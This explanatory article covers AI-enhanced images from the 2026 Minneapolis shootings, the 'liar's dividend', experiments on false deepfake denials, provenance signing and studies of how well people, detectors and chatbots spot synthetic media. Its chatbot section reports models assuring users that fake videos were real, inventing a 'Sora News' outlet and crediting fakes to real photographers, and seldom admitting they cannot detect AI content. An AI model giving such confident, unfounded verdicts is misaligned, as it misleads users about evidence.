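Enhancement software can't recover detail that the camera never captured. Suppose a hand fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels in a video and the software enlarges it to 40 by 40. The original supplies 100 pixels, and the software has to generate the other 1,500 based on its training pictures. The hand may look convincing, but its shape and whatever it holds are partly guesses.

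Some of the guesses in this case were absurd. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) points to an agent with no head or hands and a leg that blends into a gun on the ground. A less obvious error was more dangerous, because some people who saw the image thought Pretti was holding a gun before the agents shot him, according to Lead Stories (2026), an American fact-checking site.

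An AI-manipulated image shared on social media showed Alex Pretti holding a gun, which would matter a great deal to anyone judging whether the shooting was justified. Briceño rated the claim false for PolitiFact in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*. Authenticated footage shows an agent taking the gun from Pretti's holster.

This picture would have been harder for viewers to check than the others, because the shooting did happen and the image did come from real footage. The headless agent was a clear sign of AI, but it did not show which other details were wrong, and viewers might even have dismissed a real killing as invented. To find out what was in Pretti's hand, they had to find the matching moment in the original videos and go through it frame by frame. Those videos were widely shared on social media, so a patient viewer could have done this,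 but most people would sensibly leave it to fact-checkers.

The picture kept spreading despite the work of fact-checkers. According to *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality*, one enhanced image of the shooting had more than 9 million views on X, even though users had attached a note saying AI had enhanced it. PolitiFact was consulting a specialist by 26 January. Three days later, Senator Dick Durbin displayed the enhanced image on the Senate floor while condemning the killing, and shared a video of his speech. His office told AFP, in a report carried by Channels TV, that staff hadn't realised the picture had been edited.

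Durbin did not need a fake image, because genuine footage of the shooting was available. The enhanced image added only sharpness and errors, and his opponents could then point to the headless agent instead of answering what he said about the killing.

Enhancement can also harm uninvolved people. After an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis earlier in January, people misidentified the officer using AI-generated images, according to Giancarlo Fiorella, research director of the investigative group Bellingcat, in CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026). Software that sharpens an unclear face produces a plausible face, which may resemble a stranger.

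The cable channel MS NOW also aired a portrait of Pretti that had been altered with AI, which made his shoulders look broader, among other changes. The channel said it had taken the picture from the internet without realising it was edited, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). The change was trivial compared with an imaginary gun, but viewers who turned to the channel because they distrusted pictures on social media would still have seen an edited one.

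## Genuine recordings dismissed as fakes

The enhanced image from Minneapolis gave people an excuse to doubt a killing that bystanders had filmed. But someone embarrassed by a genuine recording can raise doubts even without a flawed copy, by claiming that AI made the recording.

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*. They describe two ways a guilty person could use deepfakes to escape blame. The person could produce a fake that seems to contradict the accusation, which is risky because an expert may expose it. Or they could denounce the genuine recording as a deepfake, which takes no technical skill and leaves no forged file to examine.

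Chesney and Citron claim that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. People who have learned that videos can be faked more readily believe that a particular video is fake. Chesney and Citron also expected liars to benefit from existing distrust of the news and from people's tendency to believe what suits them.

People do try to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, though the following cases don't show that the tactic works. RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025) cites lawyers for Tesla who tried to walk back claims by the company's chief executive, and an Australian politician who tried to discredit footage of himself snorting a white substance.

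An allegation of fakery can also be too vague to test. Four days after riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that he didn't identify the images. He may well have been right that fakes were circulating, but viewers couldn't check his claim and could apply it to any footage they disliked.

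### Two recordings and a rumour in Sudan

In April 2023, civil war broke out in Sudan between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) compared how people on X responded to an AI-generated recording and to a genuine one that a politician had called AI-generated.

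She collected roughly the 100 most-liked text comments on each post and labelled them as trusting, distrusting, indifferent or irrelevant. She then gave each distrusting comment one to three further labels for the reasons it contained.

Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted the AI-generated recording in March 2024. He presented it as a conversation between al-Burhan and a senior officer, and accused the general of planning an attack on civilians and telling his troops to take over their houses. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that AI had produced it.

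Of the 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust. Mohamed reports that only 10.3% of the distrustful comments mentioned AI, so the distrust is not clear evidence of resistance to a deepfake.

This figure seems to be a share of the reasons rather than of the comments. The percentages for all the reasons add up to about 100, whereas shares of comments would normally add up to more if some comments gave two or three reasons. The percentages fit a total of 146 reasons, 15 of them about AI. If those 15 came from different people, about 17% of the 87 distrustful comments mentioned AI, which is higher than the published figure but still a small minority.

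| Reason for distrusting the al-Burhan post | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the source | 37.0% |
| Factual objections to the post | 19.2% |
| Disagreement with the post's account, without disputing the recording | 16.4% |
| Support for al-Burhan or the army | 15.1% |
| Use of AI | 10.3% |
| Other | 2.1% |

Some of the people counted as distrustful had apparently believed the recording. One defended the order, which existed only in the synthetic recording, by arguing that the buildings al-Burhan mentioned stood near military sites and that the RSF would bomb them, so the army might as well use them.

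Mohamed concludes that political alignment and attitudes to the source shaped these judgements more than any skill at detecting AI. If so, the same people might believe a more convincing fake from a source on their own side.

The evidence for political bias is less clear than the evidence that people rarely discussed AI. Distrusting an unfamiliar foreign presenter can be sensible, and some commenters correctly rejected Gould's claim that al-Burhan led the Muslim Brotherhood. A person may also notice that a voice is synthetic but comment on something else. Mohamed acknowledges that comments are an imperfect guide to belief and that people who comment may be more political than those who only read.

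In 2023, a genuine recording of a private conversation involving Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, leaked, and he posted a statement that his opponents had made it with AI. Of 105 comments taken from the most popular replies, 91.4% rejected his explanation and only two (1.9%) accepted it. Ardol received almost no liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake, at least from these commenters.

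Commenters most often argued that AI couldn't have produced such a conversation. One pointed to the overlapping voices and a satnav talking in the background. Another told Ardol that he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking. The technical argument was reasonable in July 2023, but it depended on the limits of the software at the time. Ordinary video generators now produce conversations with background sound, so more people might believe Ardol today.

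A rumour about Hemedti was much more successful than Ardol's denial. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that he was dead and that AI had generated all evidence that he was alive. Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after his supposed death. Only 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or weren't sure.

Hemedti's enemies spread this rumour; he did not start it to escape blame. Many people wanted it to be true, and in the same survey a third of respondents said they had felt happy at the news of his death. Other versions of the rumour involved a twin or a humanoid robot instead of AI. So the 47.4% is good evidence that many people can doubt a genuine video, but it doesn't show how much of the doubt came from AI.

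In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to spur a failed military coup, according to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024).

### Experiments on politicians who cry "fake"

Case studies can't show how a politician would have fared without the denial. To find out, Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

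Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Across the five experiments, 11,820 people read about a scandal and 3,467 watched one on video. In four of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either no response or an invented statement from the politician claiming that the story was false or that the video was a deepfake. In the statement, the politician either appealed to general uncertainty about what is true or blamed political opponents.

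Both versions worked against text reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who saw a false denial. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

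The same claims mostly failed against video. Two experiments tested both versions of the statement, and three of the four comparisons showed no clear gain in support. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

That exception could be an early sign of what Chesney and Citron predicted. The share of participants who had never heard of software that produces fake video fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. But the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and it recruited people through a different company. The researchers couldn't tell which of these differences mattered.

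The results for text are weaker evidence about AI than they might seem. A newspaper can misquote a politician without a deepfake, and politicians denied unwelcome quotations long before voice cloning. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial and with an apology. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, and the latter difference could easily be due to chance. They accept that the modern liar's dividend may be no larger than the benefit liars have always received.

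False denials also had a less consistent effect on belief than on support. In one text-only experiment in November 2022, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician "really said" the offensive words, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a false denial. The earlier comparisons with silence, which used a vaguer question, found no clear fall in belief. Some participants may therefore have liked the politician more for fighting back, even if they were not persuaded that he was innocent.

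### A newer test with genuine video

All of that fieldwork predates the realistic video generators now in wide use. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) repeated the test with video alone in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, but they collected their data in early 2024.

In one study, 182 German participants watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians speaking with slurred words and long pauses. The researchers asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement that either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

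This time, falsely calling a video a deepfake helped the politicians. Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. The claim also made participants more suspicious of the videos. On a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated, the average rating rose from 4.1 to 5.2 for one politician's video and from 3.3 to 4.1, close to undecided, for the other's.

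This result may not contradict the earlier video results, because the two studies made different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared a false denial with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. An apology amounts to an admission, so it could have lowered the politicians' ratings even if the lie didn't raise them. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw no response, so their experiment can't show whether the lie helped or the apology hurt.

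The researchers' analysis is consistent with this explanation. They could attribute only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference between the two groups, about a sixth, to greater suspicion that the video was fake. A politician caught on camera might therefore do much better by calling the video a deepfake than by telling the truth, though little better than by staying silent. This would give politicians an incentive to lie even if few viewers believed them.

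The participants were also mostly students, and they watched English-language clips of foreign politicians they didn't know. American voters, by contrast, might recognise the politician's normal way of speaking, find other reports of the incident, or rally to their own party.

The Utah Valley University study of June 2026 used more recent synthetic video. According to TechBuzz News (2026), it showed 632 Americans a real or synthetic video about a fictional ballot initiative and measured whether their votes changed. KSL reports that participants identified real videos as authentic only half the time. A politician could exploit that much doubt with a false denial, but the study didn't test denials. Neither it nor the earlier experiments show how much a politician would gain in 2026 by denying that a genuine video is real.

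### Worry, trust and belief

Surveys often find that people are very worried about deepfakes. In the UK survey *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 90% of respondents were concerned. But the survey covered sexual images made without consent and scams that clone a relative's voice, as well as deepfakes of politicians. Someone could be concerned about all of these and still trust news photographs.

Schiff and colleagues found that when politicians falsely called a scandal fake, this didn't lower general trust in the media compared with silence. They asked participants whether they agreed with the statement "I trust the media", and with a second statement about whether news coverage is fair. Trust was already low among people who saw a scandal but no denial. In this group, 28% and 33% agreed with the first statement in the two experiments of early 2021, and 23% did in both experiments of November 2022.

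Grohmann and colleagues used the same two statements and also found no effect of the deepfake claim. Participants who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak. The distrust may also have come first, since people who already distrust the media have more reason to suspect a video.

Neither statement mentions photographs or recordings. A reader may think a newspaper's reporting is slanted and still accept that its pictures show real events.

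*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), a study of how well people and software recognise AI-generated images, asked participants which answer they leaned towards "when you cannot decide whether an image is AI-generated or real". The researchers interpreted the responses as evidence of a crisis of trust that could lead people to doubt genuine news.

How people classified the images suggests a less gloomy conclusion. With everyday scenes, participants correctly accepted 80% of the real images but recognised only 58% of the AI-generated ones. They were about twice as likely to accept a fake as to reject a real picture. When looking at an image, people may not respond to doubt the way they say they do, and they may also feel sure more often than they should.

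The same study is relevant to Chesney and Citron's prediction about education. After learning from a few examples, participants recognised 56% of AI-generated images, up from 42%, and accepted 82% of real ones, up from 78%. At least in this test, teaching people about fakes didn't make them more suspicious of real images.

Other kinds of teaching may make people more likely to doubt genuine recordings. Mohamed notes the criticism that games meant to inoculate players against misinformation increase general scepticism more than the ability to tell true from false. A warning that "anything could be fake" gives people a reason to doubt a genuine recording but doesn't help them check it. Practice with real and synthetic examples at least shows them that some pictures can be trusted.

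### What a missing signature would imply

If cameras attached a signed record of origin to each recording, politicians would find it harder to dismiss a genuine one as fake. But widespread signing would also change how people should judge unsigned recordings.

Suppose that 1,000 recordings are in circulation, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and that nobody can sign a fake. If no cameras sign their recordings, a recording picked at random has a 90% chance of being genuine. If half of the genuine recordings are signed, the unsigned ones include 450 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, so an unsigned recording has an 82% chance of being genuine. If nine in ten genuine recordings are signed, the unsigned ones include only 90 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, and the chance falls to 47%.

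In general, if a share *g* of all recordings is genuine and a share *s* of the genuine ones is signed, the probability that an unsigned recording is genuine is:

g(1 − s) / [g(1 − s) + 1 − g]

The number of fakes stays the same, but as more genuine recordings are signed, fakes make up a larger share of the unsigned ones. This is the only reason an unsigned recording becomes less credible.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) adds a detector to this calculation. The table applies this formula to the same example, assuming that the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings.

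| Share of genuine recordings signed | Unsigned, no detector | Unsigned, passes a detector that catches 70% of fakes | Unsigned, passes a detector that catches 90% of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| 90% | 47% | 74% | 90% |

A good detector would restore most of the lost credibility. But detectors tend to do worse on clips from newer generators, and one that flags real and fake recordings equally often would give the same figures as the "no detector" column.

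Darapaneni and colleagues see the falling credibility of unsigned recordings as part of how signing works. They say it puts "a price on not signing", and they expect campaigns to sign every recording they want people to believe. That seems fair for a campaign with a press office and new cameras, but a bystander's video of a shooting would also lose credibility if it was filmed on an old phone that couldn't sign it.

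Even a witness whose phone can sign recordings may choose not to, because the signed record can include the device, the time and the signer's identity, which can endanger someone filming soldiers or police. Signed recordings can also lose this data before they reach viewers. Darapaneni and colleagues note that WhatsApp strips it by default. The formula should therefore use the share of genuine recordings that still carry a signature when people see them.

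Dismissing genuine recordings as fakes could have serious consequences in court. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article on the International Criminal Court, gives the hypothetical example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. It argues that such a challenge can help the defence even if it never persuades the judges, presumably because the other side must spend time and money answering it. If most cameras digitally signed their recordings, the commander's lawyers could also ask why the video had no signature.

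Perhaps nobody in the area owned a phone that could sign recordings. In that case, the 47% figure would be the wrong one to use, because it applies to a recording drawn at random from the whole set. Where no genuine recording would be signed, a missing signature is not evidence of whether this one is genuine. Judges and editors should therefore ask how likely it is that a genuine recording from this particular source would have a signature. Forgers, however, may claim that their clips came from old phones.

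Other assumptions are also doubtful. Someone might get a valid signature for a fake, for example by playing it on a screen and filming it with a camera that signs its recordings, and other attacks can make real files look synthetic. The share of fakes won't stay at 10%. It could fall if signing makes forgery less rewarding, and it probably differs between clips of a minister taking a bribe and clips of a minister opening a school.

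The formula also describes how a careful person should reason, and Darapaneni and colleagues suspect that voters mostly don't update their beliefs this way. Comments on the al-Burhan recording suggest the same, since about half of the reasons for distrust were either suspicion of the source or support for the general and his army. Such viewers might count a missing signature against a clip only when the clip didn't suit them.

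Finally, the calculation leaves out other evidence about the event. Suppose that a second, independent video turns up, and that this happens 20 times as often for genuine recordings as for fakes. The unsigned recording's chance of being genuine would then rise from 47% to about 95%. Several people filmed Alex Pretti's shooting, so anyone falsely claiming that one of the videos was synthetic would have had to explain the others. A missing signature would hurt witnesses who film alone the most, because they have no other video to support theirs.

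## How well viewers and checking tools tell real from fake

A person who finds an unsigned clip of an event and has no other video to compare it with can judge it by eye, run it through detection software, ask a chatbot or post it for strangers to examine. Researchers tested all four methods in 2025 and 2026. The results ranged from nearly useless to fairly good, and some of the most striking scores are easy to misread.

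### The DF26 experiment

The most relevant test for political video is DF26, a collection of 271 real and 2,420 synthetic clips of people speaking in public, which Shykula and colleagues released in September 2026. The real clips show people talking to a camera, giving studio interviews or making official statements. The researchers made the fakes by giving seven video generators AI-written descriptions of the real clips. They also made a second set from the real clips' first frames, using only the three open-source generators.

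Because of this matching, the fakes show people and rooms similar to those in the real clips, so viewers couldn't spot fakes just by the kind of scene. One important gap is that the test has no commercial fakes of official statements, such as a minister announcing a policy, because the researchers used the four commercial generators through a platform whose terms restricted them.

Every clip lasts five seconds and has no sound. The researchers rejected footage with visible text, such as captions or a news ticker. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged 30 clips per session and could replay each one up to ten times. They didn't know that exactly half were fake. Ten of the 30 clips came from DF26 and the rest from two other deepfake collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2. The researchers collected 232 sessions but didn't record who took part, so they estimate from the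 timing that 118 people did.

The volunteers' 52.6% success rate on the DF26 fakes, compared with 76.0% on the real clips, hides large differences between the generators.

| Generator | Fakes caught, made from a description | Fakes caught, made from a first frame |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 (commercial) | 76.5% | – |
| Wan 2.6 (commercial) | 75.2% | – |
| Kling 3.0 (commercial) | 58.5% | – |
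| Veo 3.1 (commercial) | 47.5% | – |
| Wan 2.2 (open-source) | 52.1% | 33.6% |
| LTX 2.3 (open-source) | 45.4% | 25.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open-source) | 42.7% | 46.0% |

Each percentage comes from roughly 100 to 130 answers, so a gap of a few points could be luck. The gap between 76.5% and 25.2% could not. (The counts behind the table add up to 588 correct answers out of 1,151, or 51.1%, slightly less than the published 52.6%, but the difference is too small to matter.)

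The hardest fakes to spot came from LTX 2.3, a free model that took about three minutes to make each clip on one high-end graphics processor. Viewers caught clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 most often, even though it had the highest public leaderboard rating of the seven video generators. A higher rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a generator's clips are harder to spot as fake.

Clips from the video generators LTX 2.3 and Wan 2.2 were much harder to identify as fake when they started from a real frame. This is probably because the face, room and light came from a genuine recording, so only the movement could reveal the fake. The clips were also only five seconds long, which left little time for visible errors.

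### What guessing would look like

Volunteers did better than chance in the study by Shykula and colleagues, calling 52.6% of the fake clips fake but only 24% of the real ones. The researchers describe the 52.6% as near chance, but random guessing would also have labelled about half of the real clips fake.

Viewers called real clips fake 24% of the time, so they would call a synthetic clip fake just as often if it looked exactly like a real one. A perfect fake would therefore score 24%, not 50%. The researchers make this point about the LTX 2.3 clips, which scored 25.2%, almost the same as a perfect fake. The 52.6% score is more than twice that of a perfect fake, so the volunteers must have noticed something wrong with many of the clips it covers.

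One way to allow for this is to average the success rates on fakes and real clips, which gives a balanced accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Psychologists often use another measure, called sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say "fake". It assumes that each clip gives the viewer an impression of how fake it looks, and that these impressions follow a bell curve of the same width for real and synthetic clips. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is:

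d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real clips called fake)
= z(0.526) − z(0.240) ≈ 0.065 + 0.706 ≈ 0.77

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of zero would mean viewers couldn't tell the clips apart. At 0.77, the curves for real and fake clips overlap a lot, and about 22% of fakes would look more genuine than the average real clip.

The same volunteers had a d′ of 1.35 on CelebDF++ and 1.13 on DeepSpeak v2, which mostly contain altered or animated faces instead of fully generated scenes. Newer generators have therefore made the task much harder but not impossible. Results also varied widely by generator, from a d′ of 1.43 for Grok Imagine to 0.04 for LTX 2.3 with a first frame, where the volunteers did barely better than guessing.

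### Rare fakes in an ordinary feed

Half of the clips in the experiment were fake. Fakes may be much rarer in a social media feed. If so, a larger share of the clips that viewers flag as fake there will be false alarms, as with detectors.

If 2% of the clips in a feed were synthetic, a viewer who judged them as well as the volunteers did would correctly identify about 105 of the 200 fakes in every 10,000 clips. They would also call 2,352 of the 9,800 real clips fake, so only about 4% of the clips they called fake would be synthetic. The 2% is an illustrative assumption, and the 4% depends heavily on it.

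| Share of clips that are synthetic | Chance that a clip the viewer calls fake is fake | Chance that a clip the viewer accepts is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 69% | 38% |

If 2% of clips were synthetic, this viewer would be right about 76% of the time. Someone who believed every clip would be right 98% of the time but would miss every fake.

People are probably less suspicious when they scroll through a feed than when a researcher asks them to look for fakes. Suppose viewers scrolling through a feed call only 2% of real clips fake. With the same d′ of 0.77, they would catch only about 10% of the fakes. They would reject 20 fakes and 196 real clips, so about 9% of their rejections would be correct.

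This viewer would wrongly dismiss far fewer genuine recordings but believe nine fakes in ten. Becoming more or less sceptical only trades one kind of mistake for the other, and people who advise viewers to "be more sceptical" don't always mention that doing so means dismissing more genuine recordings. To reduce both mistakes, viewers need better evidence, such as a trustworthy report of the same event.

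### Why other studies report such different scores

People were poor at telling real media from fake before the current generators existed. Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers found that human accuracy was near chance, according to Shykula and colleagues. Later results range from barely better than guessing to quite good, and much of the variation comes from how researchers chose the fakes.

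*The Turing Reel* (January 2026), published by the video company Runway, is the largest of the recent video tests. Its 1,043 participants each judged 20 five-second clips, half of them real stock footage and half made by Runway's own Gen-4.5 model from the first frames of such footage. They were right 57.1% of the time. Accuracy was 58% to 65% on clips of people and 45% to 47% on clips of animals and architecture.

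Runway has a commercial interest in showing that its videos look real. But it generated each clip only once and didn't select the best results, so a forger who made several attempts could probably produce more convincing fakes.

The company's headline finding, that over 90% of participants couldn't reliably tell the difference, is much less informative than the average score. The company counted people as successful only if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. Someone who would be right 65% of the time in the long run would reach 15 only about a quarter of the time, so most people with that much skill would count as failures. If all the participants had the same 57.1% chance on each clip, about 8% would have passed by luck, close to the 9.5% who did. The test was too short to show how many people are skilled at spotting fakes.

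In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips of eight to twelve seconds, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video. The participants were right 60% of the time overall. They correctly identified as fake 79% of the clips made from a still image, 49% of those in which AI had extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame, and only 43% of those made from a text description.

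Those results seem to contradict DF26, where clips started from a real frame were usually harder to detect. However, Sarfraz and colleagues used a different generator for each method, so the difference may come from the software. Their still-image clips came from an earlier LTX model than the one that produced the hardest clips in DF26.

Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the synthetic ones AI-generated, so they said "AI" slightly less than half the time. These averages don't support the paper's conclusion that participants had a general bias towards assuming clips were synthetic. Participants were particularly suspicious of natural scenery, and called about half of the real footage of it AI-generated.

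Results differ most in studies of still pictures. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on portraits and found an average accuracy of 85.2%. The fakes came from the July 2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found an accuracy of only 54% among 165 people who judged pictures of men and women.

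Pavão ran each prompt several times in the image generator Midjourney and kept the most realistic results. He argues that people who post fakes do the same. If so, tests that use typical output overestimate how well people can spot a careful forger's images. Kim and Kim's participants, by contrast, often relied on a "painting-like" look, which a forger choosing among several pictures could avoid. Two thirds of the portraits in that study were AI-generated, so a person who always answered "AI" might have scored about 67%.

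| Test | Material | Fakes caught | Real items accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Public speaking, seven generators | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and scenery | 57% | 64% | 0.53 |
| Runway | Stock footage, one generator | 56.1% | 58.0% | 0.36 |
| Pavão | Pictures of people, best fakes selected | 51.8% | 55.8% | 0.19 |

The d′ figures in the table are calculated from each study's published percentages. They can't be used to rank the groups of viewers by skill, because each group saw different material. All four are between zero and one, which indicates that people have some, but limited, ability to tell real from fake.

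Age also seems to matter. Among Kim and Kim's participants who used phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, which would put a 65-year-old about 24 points below a 25-year-old. On computers, the gap would be only about nine points. Participants chose their own devices, so the screen may not be why the gap was larger on phones, but the finding is worrying because many people see the news on a phone.

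### Sound, source and time to search

Most of these tests deliberately removed the sound, the source and the context that people would normally have. Most of the speakers in DF26 were also strangers, whereas voters may know how a prime minister usually talks.

A flat voice or badly matched lips may expose a fake video, but realistic voices, like those in the fake RTÉ bulletin, can make one more convincing.

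The source and context can be far more useful than anything in the picture. Someone who would fail a five-second test might still have found out that the RTÉ bulletin was fake with a quick search. The experiments don't measure this ability, so they may underestimate how well the public can detect fakes.

However, participants in an experiment know that some of the clips are fake, and they look closely at each one. Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per picture on average and tended to do better when they took longer. People scrolling through a feed often won't look for that long, and most will never check another source. Laboratory scores may therefore overstate how well distracted viewers do when they don't check, although they may understate how well suspicious viewers do when they can.

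### Detection software

Detection software can also be unreliable. The nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested scored at most 69.7% on DF26, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The same detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on CelebDF++, but the one with the highest score there scored only 49.8% on DF26.

If the bell-curve assumption holds, the student volunteers' d′ of 0.77 equals a score of about 71% on the same scale, so they did roughly as well as the best of the nine detectors.

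Some detectors did much worse than guessing on particular generators. The detector Effort scored 13.6% on clips from Grok Imagine, so it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real footage. Reversing its verdicts would work very well, but only for someone who knew which generator had made the clip. Another detector, PwTF-DVD, scored 92.9% on clips that Wan 2.2 had made from descriptions and 26.7% on clips from Veo 3.1. A single advertised accuracy figure would not show differences this large.

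To find out how much the detectors' old training data contributed to their errors, the researchers retrained the best detector, GenD-PE, on scenes of official statements from one open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. They then tested it on the other two kinds of scene.

| Clips tested | Original GenD-PE | Retrained GenD-PE |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 66.5% | 96.8% |
| Veo 3.1 | 76.6% | 95.6% |
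| Wan 2.6 | 88.3% | 93.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| LTX 2.3, from a first frame | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| Average over all generators and methods | 76.0% | 82.3% |

The gains on Grok Imagine and Veo are impressive because the detector had not been trained on clips from either. They show that much of the original failure came from outdated training rather than a lack of traces in the clips. But retraining also made the detector worse on LTX 2.3. Retraining on Wan 2.2 clips instead barely changed the average, and retraining on LTX 2.3 clips lowered it to 72.3%. A developer would have had little way to know in advance which of the three generators' clips would help. Regular retraining seems necessary, but each new version also needs testing on many generators before anyone relies on it.

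People and software also fail on different clips. Viewers could hardly tell the LTX 2.3 fakes from real footage, but these were among the easier fakes for several detectors. Viewers caught the Grok Imagine clips most often, yet eight of the nine detectors did worse than guessing on them. A newsroom could therefore benefit from using both people and software. An ordinary viewer is less likely to benefit, because the detectors are research programs whose scores need interpretation.

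### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested this in January for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. They used OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to make 20 videos illustrating false claims that had spread online. Sora puts a moving logo on its videos, so they used a free online tool to make a second copy of each without it. They then asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each copy.

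| Chatbot | Failure rate with the Sora logo | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

The chatbots succeeded mostly by reading the logo, which they sometimes misinterpreted. In one answer, Grok described a video as a news segment from "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist.

The failures include answers in which the chatbot declined to judge, which do less harm than a false assurance. But the chatbot explained that it couldn't detect AI-generated content in only 2.5% of the tests with ChatGPT, 10% with Gemini and 13% with Grok. An OpenAI spokesman confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't do this. A user who received the answer "The video does not appear to be AI-generated" would have had no reason to suspect this limitation.

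All 20 videos were fake, so the test can't show how often chatbots wrongly dismiss genuine recordings.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, and 136 members of the public could tell authentic photographs from synthetic ones. It used 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food, and 1,200 synthetic counterparts made with six image generators. The models never classified an authentic photograph as synthetic, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image, while the human participants caught 48.5%.

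An "AI-generated" verdict from these models would be worth taking seriously, but a "real" verdict would be almost no evidence that a picture is authentic. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be authentic or to come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If a model with the average detection rate accepts it as real, the chance that it is fake falls only from 50% to about 48%.

Asking a second chatbot wouldn't help much either, because Tan and colleagues found that the four models tended to make the same mistakes. Asking a person would help more, since the humans' mistakes were largely unrelated to the models'.

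Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, generated false evidence of election fraud, such as a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, and asked chatbots whether it was authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, says in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), that some answers linked the fakes to real events or credited them to real photographers. Such answers are worse than a wrong guess because they give users a false reason to believe the picture.

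Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. The Brennan Center repeated the test in October, after a California law had begun requiring companies to put provenance data in the images they generate, and the chatbots still failed. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most of them didn't check for that data. The January and October tests used different material, so they can't show whether the failure rate changed, but it was clearly still high after nine months in which AI models improved greatly at other tasks.

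Even a chatbot that is very good at reasoning needs other evidence, such as a hidden watermark, to recognise a fake that contains no visible mistake. In January, for example, Gemini recognised all five images that NewsGuard had made with Google's own generator, even after the testers had removed the visible mark. Companies also offer separate tools for checking their own output, though Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that these still needed improvement.

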